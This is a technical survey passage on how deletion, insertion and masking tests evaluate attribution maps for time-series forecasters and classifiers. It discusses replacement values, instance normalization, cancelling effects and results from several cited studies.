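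Keeping the top k of N values produces the same window as deleting the bottom N − k, so a retention curve is the least-relevant-first deletion curve read backwards. An insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced window and restores values in order of importance, also traces the retention curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of image models, subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. The resulting single number is convenient for ranking methods, but a middling value could come from a region that is necessary but not sufficient, or the reverse.

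Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that explainers for time-series models mostly search for sufficient regions and so highlight redundant ones. All their tests use classifiers. They define three probabilities over random replacement values, which they draw from a normal distribution fitted to each time step and channel:

- the probability of sufficiency is how often keeping the region preserves the predicted class, among cases where deleting it changes the class;
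- the probability of necessity is how often deleting the region changes the class, among cases where keeping it preserves the class;
- the probability of necessity and sufficiency is how often both happen.

A forecaster has no predicted class to preserve, so an equivalent test would need a tolerance, such as a change in the forecast of no more than 2 units of sales.

Ma and colleagues' method, TimePNS, first learns a mask that preserves the classifier's prediction. It then changes hidden factors in a learned model of the series and uses the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence to refine the mask. In one example from an epilepsy dataset, they compared masks that each covered half of the series. Keeping the half chosen by TimeX, an earlier method, preserved the prediction, but deleting it lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, so the other half must also have been sufficient.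 Deleting the half chosen by a later version of TimeX lowered confidence by 0.514, and deleting the half chosen by TimePNS lowered it by 0.740. This example covers only one series, but it shows that a mask can pass a retention test while highlighting values that aren't necessary for the prediction.

Their medical illustration of the same idea needs an extra assumption. They suppose that either of two correlated patterns in a heart recording preserves a diagnosis when kept alone, but that deleting the main one reverses it. Since deleting the main pattern leaves the other in place, the diagnosis can change only if the rest of the recording counts against it more than the replacement values did when the other pattern was kept alone.

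Ma and colleagues also compared methods only at the positions where they disagree, which would work equally well for forecasters. They took the top 25% of positions from TimePNS and from a rival, set aside the positions both had chosen, and deleted each method's remaining positions separately. This leaves two sets of the same size and makes the difference between methods easier to see, because the obvious inputs that every method finds are excluded. In five of six comparisons, TimePNS's positions more often had the larger effect on series where the classifier was confident. TimePNS trains on a necessity signal, so it should do well on this test, and the result does not show that its maps are better for other purposes.

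### Effects that cancel

Some inputs raise a forecast and others lower it, so deleting both kinds together can leave the forecast almost unchanged even if each kind has a large effect. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) showed in *TIMING* that this can badly distort comparisons between methods, though they tested only classifiers.

The forecaster that averages all eight days has the same problem. With the window mean as the replacement value, deleting the two weekend days individually raises the forecast by 2.33 and 2.08, while deleting days 5 and 3 individually lowers it by 1.05 and 0.92. These are the four largest effects, but deleting all four days together changes the forecast by only 2.44 because the effects partly cancel. Deleting days 5, 3, 4 and 2, each of which lowers the forecast, changes it by 3.44. A score based on the total change would therefore be higher for a map that highlights these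 four days, even though it misses the two most influential ones.

Jang and colleagues showed the same effect with Integrated Gradients on a classifier that predicts deaths in intensive care. They sorted the same attribution scores in two ways and deleted the top 10% of points each time. The classifier kept 97.4% of its original predictions when they sorted by absolute size, but 85.5% when they sorted by signed value, which puts the points supporting the prediction first. Sorting by signed value beat every other method in that comparison.

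Their remedy, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), deletes points in order of absolute attribution and adds up the size of each individual step:

CPD = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ⁻¹ ‖f(x₋ₖ) − f(x₋₍ₖ₊₁₎)‖₁,

where the bars mean the sum of absolute changes across the model's outputs. A rise followed by a fall now counts twice instead of cancelling. For the averaging forecaster, the four largest effects give a CPD of 6.38, and the four days with aligned effects give 3.44. A companion score, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), uses the same sum but deletes the points with the smallest absolute attributions first, so a lower value is better.

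The new scores changed the ranking of methods considerably. On the intensive-care task, the mask-learning method Extrmask had by far the highest comprehensiveness, 0.234 against 0.001 for Integrated Gradients. But its CPD over 50 deletions was 0.204, while Integrated Gradients reached 0.342 and Jang and colleagues' own variant, also named TIMING, reached 0.366. Jang and colleagues found that mask-learning methods tend to give zero importance to points that count against the prediction.

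CPD also has weaknesses. In a model without interactions, every ranking gets the same CPD once all the inputs are removed, so K must be much smaller than N. In a model with interactions, an ordering that alternates between positive and negative points can inflate the score, and Jang and colleagues warn against using signs to choose the order.

Another solution is to keep the signs of the attributions and run two tests. Ozyegen and colleagues did this by deleting the most positive inputs in one run and the most negative in another. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out the theory for models that predict a number from a table of variables. They use one ordering of the variables to raise the output as fast as possible and another to lower it. They then measure the area between the curve of the output as variables are replaced and a straight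 line from the original output to the output with everything replaced.

For a model without interactions, a random ordering has an expected area of zero, so any consistent gain over the line is evidence for the ranking. This doesn't hold when inputs interact. In the product model, with zeros as replacements, deleting any input first drops the output from 1 to 0, where it stays. The straight line passes through 0.5, so every ordering, including a random one, beats it by 0.5. Because a fixed reference line can make any ranking look good, a forecaster's deletion curve needs to be compared with those of actual random orderings.

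Interactions can also worsen the deletion or insertion score of a map that is correct by its own definition. Suppose that restoring inputs 1, 2 and 3 separately raises an output by 3, 2 and 1, but that inputs 1 and 2 overlap, so together they add 3.5 instead of 5. Shapley values split the overlap equally, giving 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Restoring the inputs in that order gives running gains of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11. The order 1, 3, 2 scores better, with gains of 3, 4 and 4.5, which add up to 11.5. Hama and colleagues built an example of this form and concluded that neither measure is wrong. A Shapley value averages an input's effect over many contexts, whereas a test measures it only in the context of the inputs already restored or deleted. A small difference in score between two good methods may reflect only this.

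### What to measure when the output is a forecast

Many studies measure how much the error grows after a deletion instead of how far the forecast moves. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the shop sells 98 units on day 9, so the original forecast of 101.7 is 3.7 too high. Deleting day 2 lowers the forecast to 97.94 and nearly eliminates the error, even though day 2 had the largest effect of any day on the forecast. Jang and colleagues note more generally that a score based on true outcomes makes the explanation less about the model and more about the data, and that deleting an input can improve accuracy if the model has learned a spurious pattern.

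*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) assigns Shapley values to blocks of related variables over a stretch of time. It scores these explanations by how much prediction error rises when highlighted values are deleted. Kim and Park tested the method on two classifiers and two forecasters. To compare it fairly with methods that score single values or whole time steps, they spread each block's score evenly over its cells and deleted the same fraction of cells for every method. Their method had the largest area under the curve of rising error on both forecasting tasks. For an electricity transformer's load, the area was 26.5, against 24.4 for the next best method. Replacing deleted values with zeros or noise instead of the mean lowered the method's score by only 4% to 5% in a separate run.

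These results show that the deleted blocks helped the forecaster predict accurately. They are weaker evidence of which inputs influenced its forecasts, especially in the second task, predicting the next day's return on the S&P 500 share index. A model of daily returns may have little accuracy to lose, so deleting an input could change its forecast substantially without raising the average error.

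A test based on error is the right choice when the attribution scores describe how inputs affect accuracy. The default scores in TempShap do, so its deletion test uses squared error. The test rescales performance so that the full window scores 1 and a fully replaced window scores 0, but scores can fall outside this range. A negative score means that a partly deleted window performs worse than one with no real data, so some of the remaining inputs are harmful, which clipping scores at 0 would hide.

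Averaging signed changes in the forecast can hide large effects. If a deletion raises tomorrow's forecast by 4 and lowers the next day's by 4, the changes cancel in an average over horizon steps. Changes can also cancel in an average over random replacement values. When an input is at its average value, random draws push a linear forecast up about as much as down, so the input scores close to zero even if each draw changes the forecast a lot. Taking absolute values before averaging fixes both problems, although signed averages are still useful for showing direction.

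The important inputs can change from one horizon step to the next, so each step should have its own ranking and deletion curve. An averaged map cannot show these differences, so testing it against every step would penalise it unfairly. Ozyegen and colleagues checked the precision of their scores at each step before averaging, and suggested giving later steps less weight where the near future matters most. Sometimes the relevant output is a feature of the whole forecast. To explain a forecaster, *PAX-TS* (2025) alters properties of the input, such as its trend, and measures the change in a chosen property of the forecast, such as its maximum, trend or value at one step. Similarly, an electricity company worried about tomorrow's peak could test how deleting inputs changes the forecast's maximum.

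Averages over windows also hide differences between series. Kechyn ran deletion and insertion tests on 30 randomly chosen series from the grocery dataset and found that the attribution order clearly beat a random order in both. But in the deletion test, the spread between series was about as large as the average advantage, so a method that is faithful on average can still give a poor map for an individual product.

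Many forecasters that produce a range of possible futures draw random samples, so running the same window twice gives two different forecasts, which adds noise to the test. If the shop's model added random variation with a standard deviation of 5 to each forecast, two single draws from an unchanged window would differ by about 5.6 on average, more than the effect of deleting day 2. Using the same random seed for the original and altered windows removes this noise when the model just adds it to the forecast. In models that generate a forecast step by step, each sampled value affects the next, so sharing a seed only reduces the noise, and the analyst still needs to average over many samples.

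CPD is particularly vulnerable to sampling noise because it adds up absolute differences. Fifty deletions of irrelevant inputs, each with a fresh draw, would give the noisy shop model a CPD of about 280. A useful check is to compute the score by running the whole procedure without changing any inputs. The analyst must also decide which part of the forecast range to test, since deleting a region might make the range much wider without moving its middle.

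### A test on a time-series foundation model

In August 2026, Li and colleagues tested six ways of ranking inputs on MOMENT, a time-series foundation model. It received 512 past steps and predicted the next 72, and the rankings covered the most recent 128 lags. To delete a lag, they replaced its value with the channel's mean over the dataset. A horizon step passes their test if it meets two conditions:

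|f(x₋ₖ)ₕ − f(x)ₕ| / (|f(x)ₕ| + ε) ≥ α

|f(x₋ₖ)ₕ − f(x)ₕ| ≥ γ × (change from deleting control lags)

The small number ε prevents division by zero, α is the minimum relative effect, and γ is a margin greater than 1. The control lags are random lags and the lowest-ranked lags. The pass rate is the share of the 72 horizon steps that meet both conditions.

Li and colleagues also report a gap, the area for deleting top-ranked lags minus the area for deleting bottom-ranked lags. A negative gap means the bottom-ranked lags had the larger effect. Each cell below gives the pass rate followed by the gap. The datasets cover an electricity transformer (ETTh1), exchange rates, influenza-like illness (ILI) and weather.

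| Ranking | ETTh1 | Exchange | ILI | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9% / 0.002 | 17.3% / 0.001 | 17.0% / −0.003 | 7.4% / 0.000 |
| Attention | 21.8% / −0.087 | 13.3% / −0.090 | 15.6% / 0.015 | 54.2% / −0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8% / 0.193 | 83.8% / 0.134 | 76.1% / 0.168 | 48.5% / 0.048 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1% / 0.343 | 67.6% / 0.222 | 44.4% / 0.028 | 64.8% / 0.060 |
| Representation shifts | 99.1% / 0.392 | 88.9% / 0.255 | 67.1% / 0.116 | 96.3% / 0.145 |
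| Representation shifts plus linear model | 96.8% / 0.313 | 59.9% / 0.150 | 50.6% / 0.081 | 72.1% / 0.075 |

The last two rows are Li and colleagues' own methods. The simpler one scores lags by how far MOMENT's internal representation shifts as the window slides forward, and it had the best or joint best pass rate on every dataset except ILI. The other adds a sparse linear approximation of the model's responses, which worsened the results throughout. Li and colleagues do not report the values of k, α or γ, so readers can use the pass rates to compare methods but not to judge how strong an effect was.

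Attention had a negative gap on three of the four datasets, meaning that deleting the least-attended lags changed the forecast more than deleting the most-attended ones. On the weather data, it still passed at 54.2% of horizon steps, more than Integrated Gradients, so a pass rate can be fairly high even when the overall ranking has no value.

The attention results also raise a question about the random control. On ETTh1, the area was 0.229 for the top-ranked lags and, by subtraction, 0.316 for the bottom-ranked lags, but only 0.115 for random lags. Both ends of the ranking also had more effect than random lags on the other three datasets. The lags in the middle of the ranking may matter least. Alternatively, attention may rank neighbouring lags close together, so that a deletion removes a continuous stretch of the series, while random deletions are scattered and leave neighbours from which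 the model can infer what is missing. If so, a method could beat the random control merely by choosing adjacent lags.

The bottom-ranked control has a more serious problem for the method based on representation shifts. In the published formula, a lag's score is a running total of terms that are never negative, so scores can only rise across the window. The shifts determine how steeply the scores rise but cannot change the order of the lags. The published weather map concentrates on recent lags, so if the experiments used the formula as printed, the top k lags were always the k most recent and the bottom-ranked lags were always the oldest of the 128.

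Ranking lags by recency alone, without looking inside MOMENT, would then have chosen the same lags and achieved the same pass rates. The high scores are good evidence that MOMENT's forecasts respond strongly to changes in its most recent inputs, but not that the representation shifts revealed this. A fairer test would delete control stretches of the same length and similar recency, which is impossible when the map always highlights the most recent stretch. Replacing that stretch with the dataset mean may also create a jump just before the forecast, and some of the measured effect could be MOMENT's response to that jump.

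## How masking misleads: unfamiliar inputs and shifted normalization

Deletion and retention tests both mask part of the input, meaning they replace its values so that the model can no longer use them. If masking a window leads to a very different forecast, the model may have lost information it relied on, or the masked window may be so unlike the training data that the model's response is arbitrary. The deletion curve can look the same in both cases.

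The choice of replacement value can account for much of a test result. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) deleted the 10% of points that Dynamask ranked highest in brain recordings from an epilepsy dataset, then measured how well a transformer classifier still separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.816 when they replaced the deleted points with the average and 0.361 when they used zeros. Both versions removed the same points, so the difference of 0.455 comes from the replacement values. With randomly chosen points, the scores were 0.939 for the average and 0.940 for zeros, so a random control would not have revealed the problem. Zheng and colleagues call zeros the most applicable replacement, but a larger drop in the score does not make the test more accurate.

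### What masked stretches resemble

The shop's lowest daily sales over the eight days are 78. If a test sets Saturday's sales to zero, the series falls by 105 on Saturday and rises by 78 the next day, whereas the largest daily change in the real window is 25. For a forecaster trained on such data, the altered window resembles a week when the shop closed unexpectedly. In electricity data, a run of zeros resembles an outage.

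If the training data include outages, the forecaster may have learned what usually follows one. Its response to the zeros then isn't arbitrary, but it still doesn't show how much the forecast depended on the deleted values, because the zeros falsely indicate an outage. In other series, zeros are normal at certain times. A solar plant produces nothing at night, so zeros in its output are unusual only during the day.

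Filling a stretch with its average avoids extreme values but produces a flat line, which resembles a stuck sensor. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* points out that the same flat line can be unremarkable in a calm series but unexpected right after a spike. At the end of the lookback window, a flat segment can also resemble a shift to a new level, and the forecaster may continue from that level.

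Random noise with the right mean and variance can still change too much from one step to the next. In a smooth series such as temperature, neighbouring values are similar. If their correlation is ρ and the series has variance s², the change from one step to the next has variance 2s²(1 − ρ), which is 0.1s² when ρ = 0.95. For independent draws with the same mean and variance, it is 2s², or 20 times as large. The noise therefore adds rapid fluctuations, or high frequencies, that the original series did not contain.

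Most replacements also create a jump at each edge of the masked stretch. A convolutional filter that detects sudden changes will respond to these jumps regardless of what the original values were. Masking scattered points creates a jump on each side of every point, and masking the same hour of every day can add a daily cycle.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs invalidate the test

Hooker and colleagues argue that when a model does worse on masked inputs, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing information or the change in the input distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this version of the argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that for one trained model, replacing part of the input is unambiguously what changed the output. Making masked inputs familiar would have required different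 training data, which would have produced a different model. They studied text classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to other models.

Their own objection starts from people's expectation that an explanation will reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. Training teaches a model how to respond to inputs like those in its training data. On other inputs, its output depends largely on the architecture, the training settings and the random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call explanations that depend on such factors "socially misaligned" because they communicate something other than what people expect.

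Their example is BERT, a language model, trained further to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a judgement, an analyst replaces the word with a special mask symbol and compares the outputs. But the symbol never appears in the sentiment data, so the model does not learn from those data what to output for it, even though every explanation would depend on that output.

To find out how much masking disturbs such models, Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and compared the losses in accuracy. On one sentiment dataset, replacing words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask symbol did. They then trained new models on both masked and complete texts. These models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked texts and 0.7 points less accurate on complete ones. In a deletion test on a question-answering dataset, they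 searched at random for the words whose removal reduced the model's confidence most. Removing them lowered confidence by 55.8 points in the ordinary models and 31.6 in the new ones. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs inflate deletion scores, but the evidence is indirect because the new models may also rely on different words.

The argument assumes that masked inputs are unfamiliar, but how unfamiliar they are to a forecaster varies. A replacement value in a time series is an ordinary number that may be common at some times and rare at others, unlike a mask symbol, which is either in the training data or not. Some recent forecasters are also trained on masked series. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) trains models on windows with hidden stretches of 128 time points. For such a model, a missing stretch is familiar if the analyst marks it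 as missing in the same way as in training, but a stretch of zeros presented as real data may still be unfamiliar.

The argument also assumes that the response to an unfamiliar input depends on chance, which is not true of every forecaster. If the training data determine all of a linear model's weights, every training run produces the same formula and so the same response to a zero. But when inputs are redundant, as they often are, the data can leave weights undetermined. In the earlier forecaster βx₂ + γ(x₂ − 2x₁), the term in brackets is always zero on real data, so training can leave γ at any value. For the window (10, 20), setting x₁ to zero changes the forecast by 20γ. Training runs that end with γ at −1, 0 and 1 would therefore make identical forecasts on real data, but masking would give effects of −20, 0 and 20. Neural forecasters are vulnerable to this because neighbouring values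 in a series carry much of the same information.

One check is to train the forecaster several times from different starting weights and apply the same masks to each run. If the runs agree on real windows but not on masked ones, the measured effect depends partly on the starting weights. The disagreement may still reflect a real difference between the runs, for example if two channels are nearly identical and different runs rely on different ones. Retraining a large foundation model is rarely practical, so the analyst may have to compare several replacement values on the one available model instead.

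Hase and colleagues' objection is weaker when the goal is to learn how the model would handle a faulty sensor. If failed sensors report zeros, masking with zeros is an appropriate test. The objection therefore applies to how people interpret a masking test and does not show that the measured change is wrong.

### Instance normalization

Many forecasters rescale each lookback window before the network processes it. With instance normalization, the model subtracts the window's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, makes a forecast in these units and converts the result back:

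f(x) = μ + σ · g((x − μ)/σ),

where g is the network. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) describes the reversible version, which also includes learned scale factors, as popular. Because μ and σ depend on every value in the window, masking one value changes all the numbers that enter the network.

Suppose the shop uses a new forecaster in which g adds 0.5 times the normalized value of day 2 to 0.3 times that of day 8. Multiplying out the formula gives

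f(x) = 0.2μ + 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₈.

The window mean is 96.625, so the forecast is 19.325 + 51 + 30.3 = 100.625. Setting Saturday's sales (day 6) to zero lowers the mean by 10 and the forecast by 2, even though the network gives day 6 no weight. If the analyst freezes the mean at its original value, the forecast does not change. Other treatments of day 6 give still other answers:

| Treatment of day 6 | Mean used by the model | Change in forecast |
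|---|---|---|
| Set to zero, mean recomputed | 86.63 | −2.00 |
| Set to the window mean, mean recomputed | 98.70 | +0.42 |
| Left out when computing the mean | 99.00 | +0.48 |
| Set to any value, mean frozen | 96.63 | 0.00 |

These results measure different effects. If the till recorded no sales on Saturday, the forecast would change by −2, because the model in use recomputes the mean. The result of 0 shows that the network gives Saturday no weight of its own after normalization. Leaving Saturday out of the mean shows that its low sales pulled the forecast down by 0.48 compared with having no Saturday figure.

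The test should handle normalization the same way the attribution method does. A gradient computed through the whole model includes each day's effect on the mean, giving day 6 a score of 0.2/8 = 0.025 and day 2 a score of 0.525, so the test should recompute the mean. If the method computed the scores from the normalized values, the test should freeze the mean. Recomputing is the better default for a map of the raw series, since normalization is part of the model. Running the test both ways shows how much of the effect comes from the shifted mean and standard deviation.

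The standard deviation cancels out in this linear example but generally not in a neural network. Zeroing day 6 raises σ from 10.3 to 33.7, so every normalized difference between the other days shrinks to less than a third of its original size. Sunday's sales go from 1.81 standard deviations below the mean to 0.26 below, although the test did not change them. A network that responds to the weekend dip would react to Sunday's apparent recovery, and that reaction would look like an effect of Saturday's sales.

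Freezing μ and σ prevents this but can create an input that normal use could never produce. In a window of eight values, no normalized value can be more than √7 (about 2.65) standard deviations from the mean, but with the original statistics frozen, the zero on day 6 becomes −9.4. Replacements in a frozen test should therefore be chosen in normalized units, where zero is the window mean. Even then, the altered window will generally no longer have a mean of zero or a standard deviation of one, as all normalized training windows do.

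Frozen statistics also leak information about the masked values, which matters most in a retention test. Keeping only days 2 and 8 and freezing the mean leaves the shop's forecast at exactly 100.625, so those two days look sufficient even though the frozen mean still includes the sales of the other six. The forecast falls by 14.25 if those six days are set to zero and the model recomputes the mean, but rises by 0.98 if the mean covers only the two remaining days.

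Developers of forecasters have met the same leak in training. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct hidden values and notes that statistics computed from the full series would reveal information about them. Its mask-aware normalization uses only the visible values:

μ = (sum of visible values) / (number of visible values),

with σ computed in the same way. *CoIFNet* (2025) likewise uses only observed values when forecasting from series with gaps. As *Existence Precedes Value* (2026) points out, this is mathematically equivalent to standard normalization when nothing is missing. An analyst could therefore substitute it in a trained forecaster without changing any forecast from a complete window. The analyst would still need to put something in the gap, however, and the network may never have processed a window with one.

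Normalization also complicates explanations of models in which information should flow only from past to future. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) shows that new data change the mean and variance, which changes the normalized values of earlier data. Masking the latest value can therefore alter the network's internal representation of the whole past. An analyst who measures changes inside the network to find where it processed that value may mostly be measuring this rescaling.

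### Results that change with the perturbation

Research on time-series classifiers shows how much a comparison of attribution methods can depend on the perturbation, which is the way a test alters the input. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) tried 16 perturbations (nine that replaced single points and seven that replaced short stretches) with seven attribution methods on small convolutional networks. For each combination, they masked increasing numbers of highly ranked points and counted how many series changed predicted class.

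On FordA, a dataset of 3,601 sensor recordings in two classes, occlusion looked best when Schlegel and Keim set single highlighted points to zero. This changed the predicted class of 2,029 recordings for occlusion and between 1,743 and 1,746 for each of the other six methods. When they instead replaced short stretches with unusually low values, the plain gradient came first with 2,088 changed predictions and occlusion came last with 1,639. They compare this second perturbation to an adversarial attack, which uses inputs designed to make a model fail, and say that it does not reveal how the model normally makes decisions. They recommend combining results from several perturbations.

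In their counts, every method except occlusion changed the predicted class of between 1,743 and 1,746 recordings, or about 48.4% of the total, under each of the nine single-point perturbations. The smaller of the two classes makes up 48.7% of the recordings. Most likely, nearly every recording in one predicted class switched to the other and none switched the other way. If so, those 54 results are almost no evidence of which attribution method is best, and combining several perturbations would not help because they all push the classifier in the same direction.

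Different perturbations may also produce the same input. Replacing points with zero and with the series' own mean gave the same counts for every method on all three datasets, presumably because each series already had a mean of zero. Anyone who tries several perturbations should check that they produce different inputs after the data are standardized.

Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022) argued in *Perturbation Effect* that the most common deletion score is misleading for time series. In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) explain this with early experiments in which an unsuitable perturbation could drop a classifier's confidence from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, regardless of how relevant the altered points were. Deleting the least relevant points first then reduces confidence almost as fast as deleting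 the most relevant first. A score based only on the most-relevant-first curve cannot show whether confidence fell because the attribution map was good or because the perturbation was unsuitable.

They address this by comparing the two curves. The Decaying Degradation Score measures the gap between the curves, giving more weight to early deletions. The Perturbation Effect Size measures how consistently a method separates important from unimportant points across a dataset. The 2025 paper combines the two metrics into the Consistency-Magnitude-Index and uses several perturbations, weighted by how well they suit the model and data. It covers 23 perturbations, 12 attribution methods and five network architectures, up from eight, nine and two in the 2022 paper. No perturbation or attribution method was best for every model and dataset, and the size of the masked regions mattered less than the choice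 of perturbation.

Comparing the curves removes the effect of unfamiliar inputs only if both deletion orders produce equally unfamiliar inputs, which is often not the case in forecasting. If the top-ranked values are recent and variable and the bottom-ranked ones are old and flat, replacing the top-ranked values with a constant disturbs the series far more. The difference between the curves then still includes an effect of the mask.

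### Scores that depend on the predicted class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) showed in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that a perturbation can work for one class and fail for another. They suggest that a classifier may associate a replacement value with one class. Inserting that value into a series already assigned to that class could then reinforce the prediction, even if the attribution map had correctly identified the important points.

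They trained two convolutional classifiers, ResNet and InceptionTime, on FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices. They then tested five attribution methods on 300 series per class, deleting up to half of each series in steps of 2%. Their degradation score is the average gap in predicted probability between deleting the least relevant points first and deleting the most relevant first. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

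They subtract half the gap between the two class averages to penalize differences between classes. With two equally represented classes, the result is the average of the lower-scoring class. The table shows results for occlusion maps that use zeros as the replacement. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Dataset and classifier | Average score | Adjusted score (lower class) | Implied score of the other class |
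|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, ResNet | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer, ResNet | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.263 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In all six cases, nearly the whole score came from one class. ElectricDevices was less affected, with scores falling from 0.271 to 0.226 for ResNet and from 0.269 to 0.162 for InceptionTime. But the dataset has seven classes, and Baer and colleagues caution that averaging over all pairs of classes may understate the differences.

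The choice of perturbation could even change the sign of a map's score. For InceptionTime on Wafer, the occlusion maps scored 0.278 with zeros and −0.204 with Gaussian noise. The negative score means that perturbing the supposedly least relevant points did more damage than perturbing the supposedly most relevant ones. Since the maps and the classifier were the same in both tests, at least one of these scores is a poor measure of the maps' quality.

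Baer and colleagues suggest, based on their analysis, that learned associations with particular values cause the effect, but their results don't prove it. They examine the question further on synthetic series in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025).

Forecasting models do not predict classes, so any equivalent effect in them is an inference from these results. It would probably depend on the state of the series. Replacing the whole window produces a default forecast, and if the original forecast is already close to that default, masking can't change it much. For a solar plant, replacing past output with zeros could greatly reduce a forecast for noon while leaving one for midnight unchanged, even if the maps for both hours were equally faithful. An average over all hours would depend on how many night-time forecasts the test included.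 A sensible precaution is to report results separately for high and low forecasts, rising and falling series, or weekdays and weekends, and to look at the lowest group as well as the average.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Researchers often try to detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing masked series with real ones. Zheng and colleagues use three measures:

- Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump at every real series and adds the bumps up to estimate how common each kind of series is. The score is the average log density of the masked series, so higher is better.
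- KL divergence is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)), where p and q are the densities of the two sets being compared and the average is over series from the first. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k. Its squared value is the average similarity within the masked set plus that within the real set, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. It is close to zero when the sets have similar distributions.

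They applied the measures to four synthetic classification datasets and compared zeros, averages, values sampled from the dataset, and the output of TimeX++, their own method, which generates a complete replacement series. These are the results for two of the datasets:

| Replacement | FreqShapes: log density / KL / MMD | SeqComb-UV: log density / KL / MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −36.7 / 0.144 / 0.077 | −90.1 / 0.399 / 0.167 |
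| Average | −36.5 / 0.147 / 0.078 | −83.0 / 0.325 / 0.111 |
| Sampled from the dataset | −53.9 / 0.289 / 0.024 | −100.1 / 0.498 / 0.009 |
| TimeX++ | −28.8 / 0.096 / 0.016 | −57.9 / 0.060 / 0.078 |

On SeqComb-UV, sampled values were the worst replacement by log density and KL divergence but the best by MMD. This is probably because they have a realistic spread but do not fit the values around them, and these properties affect each measure differently. TimeX++ did best on every measure for FreqShapes but not on MMD for SeqComb-UV. Its training penalizes KL divergence from a reference set, so its good results on that measure are not independent evidence.

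A high density can be misleading too. Suppose real series consist of 200 independent values from a standard normal distribution. A flat series at zero has the highest possible density, with a log density 100 above that of an average real series, yet nobody would ever observe one. Density scores can therefore favour replacements that are too smooth. Scoring real series that were not used to fit the density estimate would show what score is normal, but Zheng and colleagues' comparison does not include any.

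For forecasters, it makes sense to compute these measures after instance normalization, because the network processes the normalized values. Density estimates are unreliable in high dimensions, and even the small Jena window has 336 values. Comparing features such as step changes, autocorrelation and frequency content may reveal more about a particular mask.

All three measures describe a set of series, so averaging can hide a few very strange windows. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* offers a score for a single series. A frozen forecaster predicts each next value, and the method summarizes how each segment behaves relative to those predictions. The score depends on how far the segments lie from familiar types of behaviour. In tests on classifiers, it achieved up to 0.99 at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, where 0.5 is chance,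 while the classifier's own confidence stayed near chance. A forecaster's prediction range may be an equally poor guide, so a narrow range around a masked forecast does not show that the masked input is familiar.

A masked window that passes any of these checks resembles real data by one measure, but the network may be sensitive to a difference that the measure doesn't capture. In the forecaster βx₂ + γ(x₂ − 2x₁), let β = 1 and γ = 50. The real window (10, 20) gives a forecast of 20. Changing the second value to 20.5 gives 20.5 + 25 = 45.5. If real values vary by several units, a smooth density estimate would be almost the same for both windows, yet the forecast more than doubles because the network responds strongly to x₂ − 2x₁, which never varied in training.

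Failing a check is not conclusive either, since a linear forecaster can respond predictably to values far outside its training data. The checks are most useful for rejecting crude masks before a test. To investigate whether the forecaster behaves normally on the remaining masks, the analyst can compare its outputs across different replacement values and, where possible, compare forecasters from different training runs.

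## Replacing a region with plausible values

Since zeros and flat lines are rare in most series, many tests fill the highlighted region with values that could have occurred. For the shop's day 2, a Tuesday, these could be average Tuesday sales, another Tuesday's sales, or a value consistent with Monday's and Wednesday's sales. Each option removes different information, so the same day can look important under one and irrelevant under another. The examples below use the shop's original forecaster, which forecasts 101.7 by adding 0.7 times day 2's sales to 0.3 times day 8's.

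### Seasonal averages and values from other windows

A seasonal replacement sets each value to the average for its point in the cycle, such as the weekday or hour, usually adjusted to the level and scale of the window. "Absent" then means that nothing unusual happened, so the test removes only the window's departure from its usual pattern.

Seasonal replacement can hide a strong dependence. In the earlier example, replacing day 2 with the Tuesday average of 101.5 changes the forecast by only −0.35, even though the day has a weight of 0.7. A forecaster that simply copied last Tuesday's sales would seem not to depend on them whenever they were close to the Tuesday average. The method works well for finding which unusual values moved a forecast, but badly for finding where the forecaster gets the weekly pattern.

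Values from other windows remove more of the original information. Suppose the shop sold 88, 95, 101, 108 and 115.5 units on five other Tuesdays, which also average 101.5. Inserting each figure changes the forecast by −9.8, −4.9, −0.7, +4.2 and +9.45. The average change is still −0.35, but the average size of the change is 5.81. "Absent" now means that day 2 could have been any Tuesday, and the spread of the changes shows how much the forecast depends on that day's sales.

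An analyst can also replace a whole stretch with one from another part of the series. A weekend copied from another week keeps a realistic change from Saturday to Sunday, and only the joins with Friday and Monday may look wrong. The copied stretch should come from a similar season, because pasting a December weekend into February would mostly test how the model responds to a change in level.

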